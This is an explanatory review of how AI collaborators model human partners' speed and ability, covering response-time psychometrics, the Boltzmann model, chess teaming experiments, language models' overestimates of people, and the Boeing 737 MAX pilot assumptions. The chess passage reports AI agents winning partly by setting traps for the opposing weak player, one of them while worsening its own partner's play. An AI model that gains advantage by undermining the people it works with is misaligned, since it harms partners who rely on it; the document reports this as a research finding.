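# How AI collaborators should model the speed and abilities of individual human partners

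## What an assistant needs to know about a human partner

An AI system that works with people has to predict what they can do, what they will do and how long they will take. A robot that passes parts along a bench needs to know when the next worker will be free, and a program that leaves half of a report to a colleague needs some idea of whether the colleague can finish it, and by when. A *partner model* is whatever the system uses to make these predictions. Some partner models are equations with a parameter for each person, and others are a single fixed number that an engineer entered. Even a system with no written model has an implicit one, because it makes assumptions about its partner whenever it times a delivery or delegates a task.

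In 2004, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues listed ten challenges for automation that works in a team. According to the list, a team player must model what the others intend and do, including whether they are having trouble. It must also predict their actions reasonably well and stay predictable itself. Stefik (2024) returned to the list in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* and judged that AI systems still fell short of it.

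### Ana and Ben

A fictional case helps to fix ideas. An assistant supplies two workers, Ana and Ben, who sort parts into bins and inspect them.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to sort one part | 40 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Median time to inspect one part | 45 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Parts sorted correctly | 90% | 50% |

Ben takes 1.75 times as long as Ana to sort a part but only 1.11 times as long to inspect one, so "Ben is slow" would be a poor summary of this table.

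Suppose a part has been lying in front of Ben for two minutes and he has not sorted it. The reason could be his ability, his speed or his preference, and a camera over the bench would record much the same picture in each case. *Ability* is the probability that a given person completes a given task correctly when trying to. Ben may be unable to tell a crack from a scratch, in which case he will get this part wrong however long he has. *Speed* is how long a given person takes over a given task, described by a distribution of times. Ben may be able to tell a crack from a scratch but need another minute because awkward parts take him that long. *Preference* is which tasks a person would rather do, among those they can do. Ben may be leaving the part for Ana because he would rather inspect.

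A partner's knowledge of the task is separate from their abilities and speed. If the foreman relabelled the bins this morning and told only Ana, Ben's hesitation is no evidence about his eyesight or his pace, and the assistant could resolve it with one sentence about the new labels. Stefik retells a similar story about a technician who spent several phone calls trying to work out why a wood stove dripped creosote. When he visited, he found that the customer had hung a five-ounce fishing weight on the air damper to stop it clinking. The customer could have reported the weight, but he didn't know it mattered and nobody had asked.

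Ben's *momentary state* is a passing condition, such as fatigue or a heavy workload, that makes his speed and success rate differ from their usual values. For example, he may be at the end of a double shift.

Each cause calls for a different response: giving the part to Ana, waiting, asking Ben what he would like to do, explaining the new labels, or holding back the next tray. Identifying the cause of a behaviour is hard, and loose vocabulary makes it harder. *Characterizing "Motor Ability" for Ability-Based Design* (Mitchell and Wobbrock, 2024) describes ability as a core concept of human-computer interaction that researchers often leave implied.

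### Equations for success and for time

Psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, offers a careful way to keep speed and ability apart. Examiners have long had to decide what to make of two candidates with the same score when one of them finished much sooner. For success they use a logistic item-response model, where an "item" is a test question or any other task. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, works with this version:

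p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that the person gets the item right, which is ability as defined above. The person's skill is θ (theta), and the item's difficulty on the same scale is b. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply p rises as skill passes difficulty, and c is the chance of getting the item right by guessing.

With a = 1 and no guessing, Ben's 50% means his skill equals the difficulty of sorting, and Ana's 90% means hers is 2.2 units above it. Allowing for guessing can change these estimates a good deal. If there are only two bins, a person who tosses a coin also sorts half the parts correctly, so the guessing term c is 0.5 and Ben's score is what we would expect from someone with no skill at the task. With four bins, c is 0.25 and the same 50% reflects real but modest skill. An assistant that stored only "Ben: 50%" could not distinguish these two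 cases.

Time needs an equation of its own. Van der Linden's illustration is a pair of sums. One examinee adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds; another adds 375, 229, 58 and 79 in 13 seconds. The second examinee took longer and may well have worked faster, since there was more adding to do. The longer sum is hardly any more difficult, either, because anyone who can manage the three-digit numbers can manage the rest. An item therefore has a time intensity, meaning the amount of labour in it, as well as a difficulty. Speed is labour divided by time, much as a car's speed is distance divided by time, and taking logarithms gives

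ln T = β − τ + ε

T is the time the person takes, β (beta) is the item's time intensity and τ (tau) is the person's speed, both on a logarithmic scale. The last term, ε (epsilon), is random variation around the expected value. It is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1/α, so a large α (alpha) means that a person's times on that item cluster tightly. Because the logarithm of T is normal, T is lognormal. It cannot fall below zero and has a long tail of slow times, which suits human work because a person can always take longer. The model dates from van der Linden's *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, which fitted it to a test from the US armed forces' aptitude battery.

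The spread of a partner's task times matters as much as the median. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.3 for sorting, Ben, whose median is 70 seconds, will take more than 103 seconds on one part in ten and less than 48 seconds on one in ten. If he and Ana start a part at the same moment, he will finish first about one time in eleven. An assistant that comes back 70 seconds after handing him a part will find him still busy half the time.

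Ana and Ben also show a limit of the equation, which gives each person a single speed, τ. Ben takes 1.75 times as long as Ana to sort, but not 1.75 times as long on every task, as a single τ would imply. One speed per person may be enough for an exam full of similar questions, but at this bench the assistant needs a speed for each person on each kind of task.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People make more mistakes when they hurry. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and van der Linden draws it as a falling curve for each person, with skill θ as a function of speed τ. A more able person has a higher curve. In a test, people settle on a working speed that suits the instructions, the time limit and their own style, and that speed limits how accurate they can be. The curve shows the best a person can do at each speed, so someone who is not really trying can perform anywhere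 below it.

Ben's 50% success rate is for the pace he has chosen. It might rise if he slowed to 90 seconds a part, and it would probably fall if the assistant pushed him to take parts faster.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy holds within one person, so comparing people doesn't reveal it. Ana is both quicker and more accurate than Ben, which is consistent with the trade-off. The only way to measure it is to make one person speed up or slow down and see how their errors change. Across people, the correlation between speed and ability can be positive or negative. In the applications that van der Linden collected, it was −0.65 on a natural-world assessment test, −0.25 on the quantitative part of a business-school entrance exam, 0.04 on a military arithmetic test and 0.30 on an accountancy exam. His explanation is that able candidates manage their time better, speeding up when the limit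 is tight and slowing down when there is time to spare.

Time limits can also make speed and ability look more closely related than they are. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed Tasks Influence the Relation between Mental Speed and Reasoning Ability* describes earlier research that separated the effect of a time limit on a reasoning test from reasoning ability. Clerical speed correlated with the time-limit effect but not with reasoning ability. A partner's speed is therefore weak evidence of their ability, and an assistant has to measure both.

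Both equations treat a person's speed and skill as constant during the work. This was nearly true in the accountancy exam, where candidates were slower at the start, but by at most 1.3 seconds on items that took about a minute. There is less reason to expect it over a working day, which is longer than an exam and has more interruptions. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes software that can fit a version of the model in which working speed changes from item to item, which is one way to account for a person's momentary state.

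### How much people differ

The Model Human Processor of 1983 was an early attempt to give designers usable numbers for human speed. In *Human Information Processor*, Card, Moran and Newell described a person as three processors (perceptual, cognitive and motor), each with a cycle time. They gave a typical value for each cycle time and a range around it, and named the resulting versions of the model Fastman, Middleman and Slowman.

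| Cycle time in milliseconds | Fastman | Middleman | Slowman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual processor | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Cognitive processor | 25 | 70 | 170 |
| Motor processor | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| One cycle of each | 105 | 240 | 470 |

In the Model Human Processor, noticing that a pen stroke has gone astray and correcting it takes roughly one cycle each of the perceptual, cognitive and motor processors. Slowman, the model's slow extreme, needs about four and a half times as long for this as Fastman, its fast extreme. The ranges behind that ratio mix differences between people with differences between tasks and conditions, and Card and colleagues deliberately set them at extreme values, so the ratio should not be read as the gap between a slow person and a quick one.

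One person's speed also varies. Higashino and Wakamiya (2025), in *Revisiting the Model Human Processor*, recorded the brain activity of ten young adults during simple recognition tasks. Some correct responses came without the electrical signal that usually marks deliberate evaluation, and those responses were faster. A sample of ten is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits the idea that people have a quick, automatic way of responding as well as a deliberate one.

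Age is the difference that researchers have studied most closely here, and its effect on speed can vary with the type of prompt. *Cognitive—Motor Interference in an Ecologically Valid Street Crossing Scenario* compared younger and older adults on a typing task. With visual prompts, the two groups were about equally accurate (95.7% and 95.1%), but the younger group averaged 1.44 seconds and the older group 1.73. Handling other tasks at the same time raised the younger group's average to 1.62 seconds, an increase equal to more than half the gap between the groups. With spoken prompts and no other task, the older group was faster, at 1.57 seconds against 1.75.

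When older people respond more slowly, the cause may be slower mental processing, trouble taking in the stimulus (because of poor eyesight, for instance), slower movement, or greater caution, according to *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020). The diffusion model can separate some of these. It treats a quick choice between two options as a build-up of noisy evidence that ends when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries. The rate of build-up reflects mental speed, the distance between the boundaries reflects caution, and the non-decision time covers perception and movement.

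Von Krause, Radev and Voß (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, applied the model to more than a million people who had sorted words and images into categories online. Responses slowed from about age 20, which the researchers attributed to growing caution and slower non-decision processes. Mental speed fell only after about 60. Dirk, Kratzsch and colleagues (2017), in *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time*, found that older adults were more cautious and their non-decision processes took 53 milliseconds longer, but evidence built up no more slowly. *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort* found slower build-up with age in two of its three tasks, but it included only older people, so the results are compatible.

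Much of this slowness, then, reflects either a choice to favor accuracy over speed or slower perception and movement. Age is also a weak predictor of how any one person will perform. In the older cohort, its strongest correlation with any of these quantities was 0.39, with non-decision time, which leaves about 85% of the variation in that time unexplained.

Disability calls for the same caution about categories. In *Input Accessibility*, Findlater and Zhang point out that past studies of age, motor ability and the use of mice and touchscreens mostly had 20 to 40 participants, sorted into groups such as "younger" and "older". They collected data from over 700 people and analysed results from 318 of them, aged 18 to 83, of whom 53% reported a motor impairment. Performance varied continuously with age in people with and without impairments, with no obvious cutoff between standard users and others.

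### Ways of being wrong about a person

An assistant that uses the same prediction for every person makes the *uniform-partner assumption*. For sorting, it might use the midpoint of Ana and Ben, 55 seconds and 70% correct, which is wrong for both. If it supplied parts at that pace, Ana would typically wait 15 seconds for each one, while Ben's tray would fill up. This assumption has a long history. Dillon and Watson (1996), in *User analysis in HCI*, complained that human-computer interaction research had no reliable way to describe users beyond broad differences in task and experience. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and concluded that the field still often neglected adaptability.

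The *optimal-partner assumption* is that the partner will act as well as the AI's own planner would. If the planner could sort every part correctly in 30 seconds, it will schedule Ben as though he could too. Ben will put half of his parts in the wrong bin, and the schedule will leave no time to catch the mistakes.

Underestimating a person is harder to notice than overestimating them, because an assistant that never gives someone a difficult task never sees them succeed at one. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, cite a 1984 study by Timothy Salthouse in which older typists were slower than younger ones at tapping a key but no slower at typing, because experience had taught them to anticipate the next characters. An assistant that knew only their ages or tapping rates would have taken work away from people who typed as fast as younger typists. A partner model should avoid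 both errors by being calibrated, meaning that people succeed on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success.

Designers have tried five broad approaches to modeling a partner. The simplest is to assume the partner is as capable as the AI, which requires no data about people. Another is to design for one standard person and choose limits that most people can meet. Machine learning researchers often train the AI with many simulated partners, hoping it will cope with unfamiliar ones. An assistant can also estimate each person's speed and abilities from their own times and errors, using equations like the ones above. Or it can skip most of the prediction and follow the person's pace, bringing Ben his next part when he reaches for it.

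## Assuming the partner is as capable as the AI

An assistant that plans its own work already has a program for choosing good actions. The simplest way to predict Ben is to run that program from his side of the bench and expect him to do whatever it picks. An engineer who does this has made the optimal-partner assumption, perhaps without noticing, because none of the code is specific to Ben.

### The case for the assumption

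An AI that assumes its partner is as capable as itself needs no data about that person. It can use the assumption from the first minute with a stranger, and nobody has to record the partner's times and errors, which the partner might reasonably object to. The assumption also lets the AI make predictions in new situations, such as a rearranged workbench, where records of past work would be little help.

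Mistakes caused by overestimating a partner are easier to notice than underestimates, because they turn up in the bins. Where errors do little harm and the assistant learns from them, it may be better to start with too high an estimate of the partner's ability than too low a one.

People also assume that others are rational. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which Alan Jern and colleagues showed participants 47 choices another person had made between groups of items. Participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item, X. For example, choosing one X candy over candies A and B together is stronger evidence of liking X than choosing it when nothing else is on offer. The rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model in which the chooser is rational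 apart from a little noise. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, the correlation was 0.93. An assistant that assumed Ben was rational would interpret his choices much as a human colleague does.

A strategy that works against an opponent can fail with a teammate. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who prepares for a perfect opponent is guaranteed a minimum result, even if the opponent turns out to be weaker. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) note in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that there is no such guarantee in cooperation, where the plan depends on the partner doing their share. This is why a schedule fails if it assumes Ben is as fast and accurate as the planner.

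### The Boltzmann model

Researchers usually soften the assumption by letting the partner make mistakes, with costly mistakes less likely than cheap ones. The standard formula is the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a distribution in physics:

P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a. Q(a) is the value of that action, usually the planner's own estimate of how well things will go if the person takes it. The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ open to the person, so that the probabilities add up to 1. β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach the perfect partner originally assumed.

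Suppose a person chooses between two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0. At β = 5, the person takes the better one with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%. At β = 1, the probability is e / (e + 1), or 73%. Only the product of β and Q matters, so a person with β = 1 choosing between actions with Q-values of 5 and 0 also takes the better one 99.3% of the time. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only after the engineer has fixed the units of Q.

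The assistant can also use the formula to infer preferences from choices. Suppose it knows that Ben values either inspecting or sorting one unit more than the other, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one he prefers. It then sees him pick up a part to inspect. By Bayes' rule, it should now be 99.3% sure that he prefers inspecting if his β is 5, but only 73% sure if his β is 1. If an engineer sets β too high, the assistant will be too sure of a person's preference after seeing a single choice.

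Using a single β for everyone allows for mistakes but still assumes that all partners are equally prone to them. Suppose there are two bins, and a correct sort is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Then β = 1 predicts that Ana and Ben will both sort 73% of their parts correctly, but the true figures are 90% and 50%. Fitting β to their pooled record doesn't fix this. If they sort equal numbers of parts, the pooled success rate is 70%, which gives β = 0.85 and a prediction that is 20 points too low for Ana and 20 too high for Ben.

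Fitting a β to each person gives 2.2 for Ana and 0 for Ben. A β of 0 means that Ben acts at random. If the assistant also uses that value for inspection, it will expect him to inspect at random, even though he may be good at it.

With two actions, the Boltzmann model has the same S-shaped curve as the item-response equation used in mental testing, but the item-response curve depends on how difficult the task is for the person, while the Boltzmann curve depends on how much worse the wrong action is. Putting a part with an obvious crack in the wrong bin may be just as bad as misplacing one with a hairline crack. The Boltzmann model then predicts the same number of errors on both, which is clearly wrong. The model also leaves out time. It can predict which bin Ben will use, but it can't represent that he takes 70 seconds to do so unless the engineer adds waiting to the list of actions.

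### Optimal behavior as a starting point

Yang and colleagues put the optimal partner to better use, as the starting point for training a model of human partners. A common way to build such a model is behavior cloning, in which a neural network learns to copy the actions in recordings of people. The network normally starts with random weights, so before training its predictions are more or less random. Yang and colleagues argue that this is a poor first guess, because people at most tasks are closer to optimal than to random. They started instead with the weights of a program that had already learned to do the task well by practicing with copies of itself, and then trained it on the recordings. Because the network could already do the task, it only had to learn how people depart from doing it perfectly.

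The experiment used Overcooked-AI, a simulation of a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. The data came from one game in each of 40 kitchens, half for training and half for testing. The networks that started from random weights delivered no soup in the five evaluation kitchens when paired with copies of themselves. Those that started from near-optimal weights came much closer to the score of the partner they were imitating.

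The two kinds of network were almost equally good at predicting the partner's next action. The game runs fast, and people spend about 55% of its time steps waiting, so a network can predict well by giving "wait" a high probability and still be useless at cooking.

The researchers then trained assistants to work with each of these partner models. Assistants trained with the near-optimal start did best in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. Assistants that assumed an optimal partner did less well and often forced the partner to change course, but they beat the assistants trained with the failed clones. Unless the partner model is good, then, assuming an optimal partner can be the better choice. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may hold especially in Overcooked, where people's strategy is much like the program's and they fall short mainly in speed.

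The experiments used a human proxy instead of real people. The proxy was a program whose settings the researchers had fitted to human data or chosen by hand to look human. Preliminary runs with two other simulated partners gave similar results. The approach also assumes that people are closer to optimal than to random. This is true of Ana's sorting, but not of Ben's if there are two bins.

### Chess with a weaker partner

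Chess is a harder test of the assumption because the partner is less capable than the AI. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired a superhuman chess program with a weak teammate, then looked for programs that would do better with that teammate than the superhuman program did.

No humans played in these experiments. The superhuman program was Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The weak teammate was Maia 1100, a program trained on game records to imitate online players rated around 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess.

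The teams played in two formats. In the *stochastic tag team*, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak member plays it, and they may not consult each other. A brilliant move is worth little if only Leela could find the follow-up. In *hand and brain*, the strong member (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak member (the hand) decides which knight to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks moves that suit his partner instead of the best moves.

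Hamade and colleagues built three agents that take the partner into account:

- **Tree** searches through future positions using only Maia's judgment of which moves are likely and which positions are good.
- **Expector** has models of the other players. In the tag team it looks two moves ahead, averages over the possible coin tosses, and picks the move with the best expected chance of winning. In hand and brain it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
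- **Attuned** is Leela after further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each agent then teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table shows each agent's share of wins, counting a draw as half a win, so 50% means the two teams did equally well.

| Strong member | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
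| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

Tree hardly ever takes a point from Leela in ordinary chess, but it is a better teammate for Maia than Leela is. Tree's weakness alone doesn't explain this, since a second Maia did terribly in the strong role. Leaving the partner alone doesn't explain it either, since Maia scored 40% when it played without a brain against Leela and its hand.

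In the tag-team games, Expector played slightly worse than Leela so that its partner, Maia, could play considerably better than the Maia on Leela's team. Leela's moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.16 percentage points, and Expector's by 1.37. Expector's Maia lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's.

Some of that gap came from sabotage, though. Hamade and colleagues found that all three agents set traps for the opposing team's weak player. A version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its own partner scored 57.0%. In hand and brain, Tree's moves made its own partner, the hand, play slightly worse than it would have unaided, and Tree won because the opposing team did worse still. An assistant at a workbench has no opponent to trick, so the 57.0% score is the fairest guide to what it could gain from modeling its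 partner.

Hamade and colleagues tested what happens when the model of the partner is wrong by repeating the games with Maia 1900, which imitates much stronger players. Agents designed for Maia 1900 beat Leela's team in both formats when Maia 1100 took the weak role. Agents designed for Maia 1100 lost in three of six cases when paired with Maia 1900, with scores as low as 37.5%. The researchers guess that agents built around weak players take risks to exploit blunders, and that these risks backfire when the blunders don't happen. This gives some support to erring toward overestimating a partner, but the reason may not apply to work without an opponent.

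A correct estimate of strength wasn't enough either. Hamade and colleagues weakened another chess program, Stockfish, until it played about as well as Maia 1100. Expector and Attuned, both designed for Maia, scored only 44.0% with it. Stockfish made different mistakes from Maia, and a single rating, like a single β, cannot represent that difference. Expector did better with programs that imitated 23 individual players, with a median score of 53.3% when it used the generic Maia nearest in rating. For two other imitated players, giving Expector a model of the particular player raised its score from 57% to 68% and from 53% to 66.5%.

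### What language models assume about people's choices

Researchers find out what a language model assumes about people by asking it to predict people's choices, because it has no β that an engineer can look up. Liu and colleagues used a dataset of more than 13,000 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, which recorded how often people picked each option. They asked five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, what a person would choose.

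When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability). GPT-4o's predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, while people's real choices correlated with it at 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's real choices at only 0.61, and those of GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the five models, at 0.64. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the same choices for monkeys, the predicted choices were less rational than those it predicted for people, and closer to people's real choices.

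The pattern disappeared without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions were noisy, apparently because it sometimes didn't use the probabilities at all, but they correlated with people's choices almost as well as before, at 0.60. Reasoning had made the predicted choices far more rational but not much more accurate.

Liu and colleagues then gave the models Jern's task of working out preferences from choices. GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.97 for the candies and 0.87 for the shocks. So the models, like people, tend to assume that others act rationally, and this assumption is wrong at least when people gamble. This weakens one argument for the optimal-partner assumption, because an assistant that interprets Ben's actions as a colleague would may seem natural to work with but can still predict them incorrectly.

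Newer models are, if anything, more rational in their own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering maximize expected gains by default. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 chose more like an expected-value maximizer, and less like people, than conversational models did. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles that were worth more than the sure amount and 3% of those worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84% and 11%.

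These results describe how the models themselves choose between gambles, and a model could maximize expected value in its own choices while correctly predicting that people don't. The results matter most for a system that assumes its partner will choose as it would, because its predictions may get worse as its own choices get better.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including the gambles that Liu and colleagues used. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular, and 100 means a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models did better, but more reasoning at answer time did not help.

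### What language models assume about people's skill

For an assistant that hands out work, predicting whether a person will succeed matters more than predicting gambles. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo tested this most directly in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (February 2026). They used recordings of ten students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems with tutoring software, 630 steps in all. Before each step, they asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that the student would get it right.

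The students got about 36% of the steps right. Given only the student's last remark, GPT-4.1 put the probability of a correct step at 69% on average, an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points. Adding the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback raised the overestimate to 46.8 points. The extra context made GPT-4.1 slightly better at predicting which steps students would get right, but the model did little better than chance in both conditions. Asking for a plain yes or no instead of a probability reduced the overestimate to 5.7 points without the extra context and 19.8 points with it.

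Borchers and colleagues compare this overestimation to the expert blind spot, the tendency of experts to forget what beginners find hard. They suspect it comes from the training data, which contain many polished solutions and few records of people getting stuck. The study was small, with ten students and one subject, and GPT-4.1 was an old model by the time they ran it in December 2025. However, they saw the same overestimation in a small open model.

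Much larger studies of exam questions have had similar results. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had more than 20 models estimate the difficulty of questions from four exams, then compared the estimates with ratings from tests on real students. The models' estimates clustered at the easy end, and being good at answering the questions did not make a model good at judging their difficulty. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the students' results and 0 means no relation, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 and GPT-5 only 0.34. On SAT mathematics, GPT-5 scored 0.25, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.55.

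An AI's own failures seem to be a weak guide to where people will struggle. Li and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right, and these estimates matched the students' difficulties even less well than the models' explicit judgments did. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a loose connection between what people and models missed in the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players make words from seven letters. The correlation was 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model family. Between 83% and 91% of human players found "data", "loll" and "acai", some perhaps with the help of the site's hints, while the models missed these words in 94% to 98% of the configurations tested. An AI that judged its partner by its own abilities would therefore underestimate them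 on some tasks and overestimate them on others.

Telling a model who it is dealing with is of limited help. Li and colleagues told models to judge the questions as a weak, average or strong student would. No single role had a consistent effect, but averaging over all of them raised GPT-5's score from 0.34 to 0.47. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The models consistently underestimated the difficulty, and mentioning a student's background in the prompt changed their estimates only slightly and in no consistent direction. Brant and colleagues warn that a model that ignores the learner's background risks applying a single notion of difficulty to everyone, as if all partners were alike.

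A model that does respond to a description of a person may rely on it too heavily. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave two models the profiles of real survey respondents and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. On responsibility for climate change, the profile explained 22% of the variation in people's answers but 91% in a GPT model's. That survey measured attitudes, but a similar problem occurs with exams. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that groups of simulated test-takers often vary too little, which makes estimates of difficulty unreliable. A model told only that Ben is "a new worker, aged 58" may be far too confident that he will perform like a typical new worker of that age.

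Results from real people help more, though not always. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, told models how often one subgroup of test-takers, such as the younger ones, had answered a question correctly, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, GPT-5 was off by only 3 percentage points on average, while repeating the subgroup's rate would have been off by about 7. On an international school test in mathematics and science, however, the models' estimates correlated with the true rates at only 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroup's own rate correlated at about 0.83, so the models would have done better to repeat it. Both tasks concern groups, whose success rates are much steadier than one person's.

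Few tests have used the models of late 2026, and those tests measure a slightly different ability. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (September 2026) gave puzzles to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and, in one condition, told them to answer as a human participant would. This tests imitation, and a model might imitate a typical person well without being able to tell whether Ben will manage the next part. The overestimates above came from models that are now at least a year old, and newer ones may have improved.

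### Simulated users and estimates of time

Testing can give an assistant the same optimism. Developers often use a language model to play the user, because real users are slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered everything relevant at the start, put up with the agent's errors and never became properly frustrated. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that simulated users know more than people do. It proposes structural limits on their knowledge, because telling a model to play a child does not remove what it knows.

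*KnowSim* (2026) compared nine leading models as assistants to simulated users whose understanding grows during a conversation. The top-ranked model depended on how much the user already knew, so a developer who tested only with well-informed users could pick the wrong model for beginners. The simulator's judgments agreed with people's 73% to 74% of the time, so the rankings may contain errors.

Most of this evidence concerns ability, and there is much less on speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how long they themselves would take over a task and then timed them. The leading models it tested, which included GPT-5, typically overestimated by a factor of four to six, giving human-like estimates of tens of seconds or minutes for work that took a few seconds. An assistant that does this could misjudge how long its own part of a shared schedule would take, even if it estimated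 Ben's part correctly.

*BRIDGE* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how many minutes a human expert would need for a task, with examples in the prompt to anchor the scale. Even a perfect estimate would be a single number for an expert, and the assistant would still have to work out how much Ben's times differ from the expert's and how much they vary from one part of the work to the next.

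## Designing for one standard person: pilots and cockpit automation

When aircraft manufacturers design automation, they have to decide what to expect of pilots long before they know who the pilots will be. An airliner can stay in service for decades, and some of its future pilots are still at school when the engineers finish the design. The engineers therefore make the uniform-partner assumption deliberately, writing down what a trained pilot will do when a system fails, and how soon, and applying that description to everyone.

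### The appeal of a fixed number

A written assumption is easy to audit because a regulator can read it, ask for the evidence and check the design against it before the aircraft carries passengers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* that requirements about human abilities leave a lot of room for interpretation, and that a structured method helps make certification consistent.

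Automation built on a fixed assumption about pilots also behaves the same way with all of them, without adjusting to how fast each one seems to be. Because crews change from flight to flight, this consistency makes the aircraft easier to learn and predict. Klein and his colleagues listed predictability among the requirements for an automated team player.

Engineers who are unsure of the number can add a margin. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on analyzing system failures, recommends building "extra conservatism" into the analysis or the design when a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption. At the workbench, an assistant that allowed 103 seconds for every part would give Ben enough time on nine parts out of ten, but leave Ana idle for about a minute on a typical part. In a cockpit, adding a margin often means sounding an alarm earlier, and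 earlier alarms are more often false.

A margin is little use if the engineers have imagined the wrong situation. This is what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either angle-of-attack sensor gave too high a reading. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

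After two MAX aircraft crashed, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorized. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

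On this basis, Boeing classified the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The classification determines how reliable a system has to be. Under the FAA's current rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. Assuming that the pilot will respond promptly can therefore raise the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10,000. The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. One faulty sensor could activate MCAS, and the design relied on the pilot to protect against this.

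FAA guidance for test flights comes closest to putting a number on "immediately". It allows one second to recognize a malfunction and one to three seconds to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an official review of the MAX, found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry group, describes the review's findings and also cites a rule on out-of-trim aircraft that uses a fixed three seconds.

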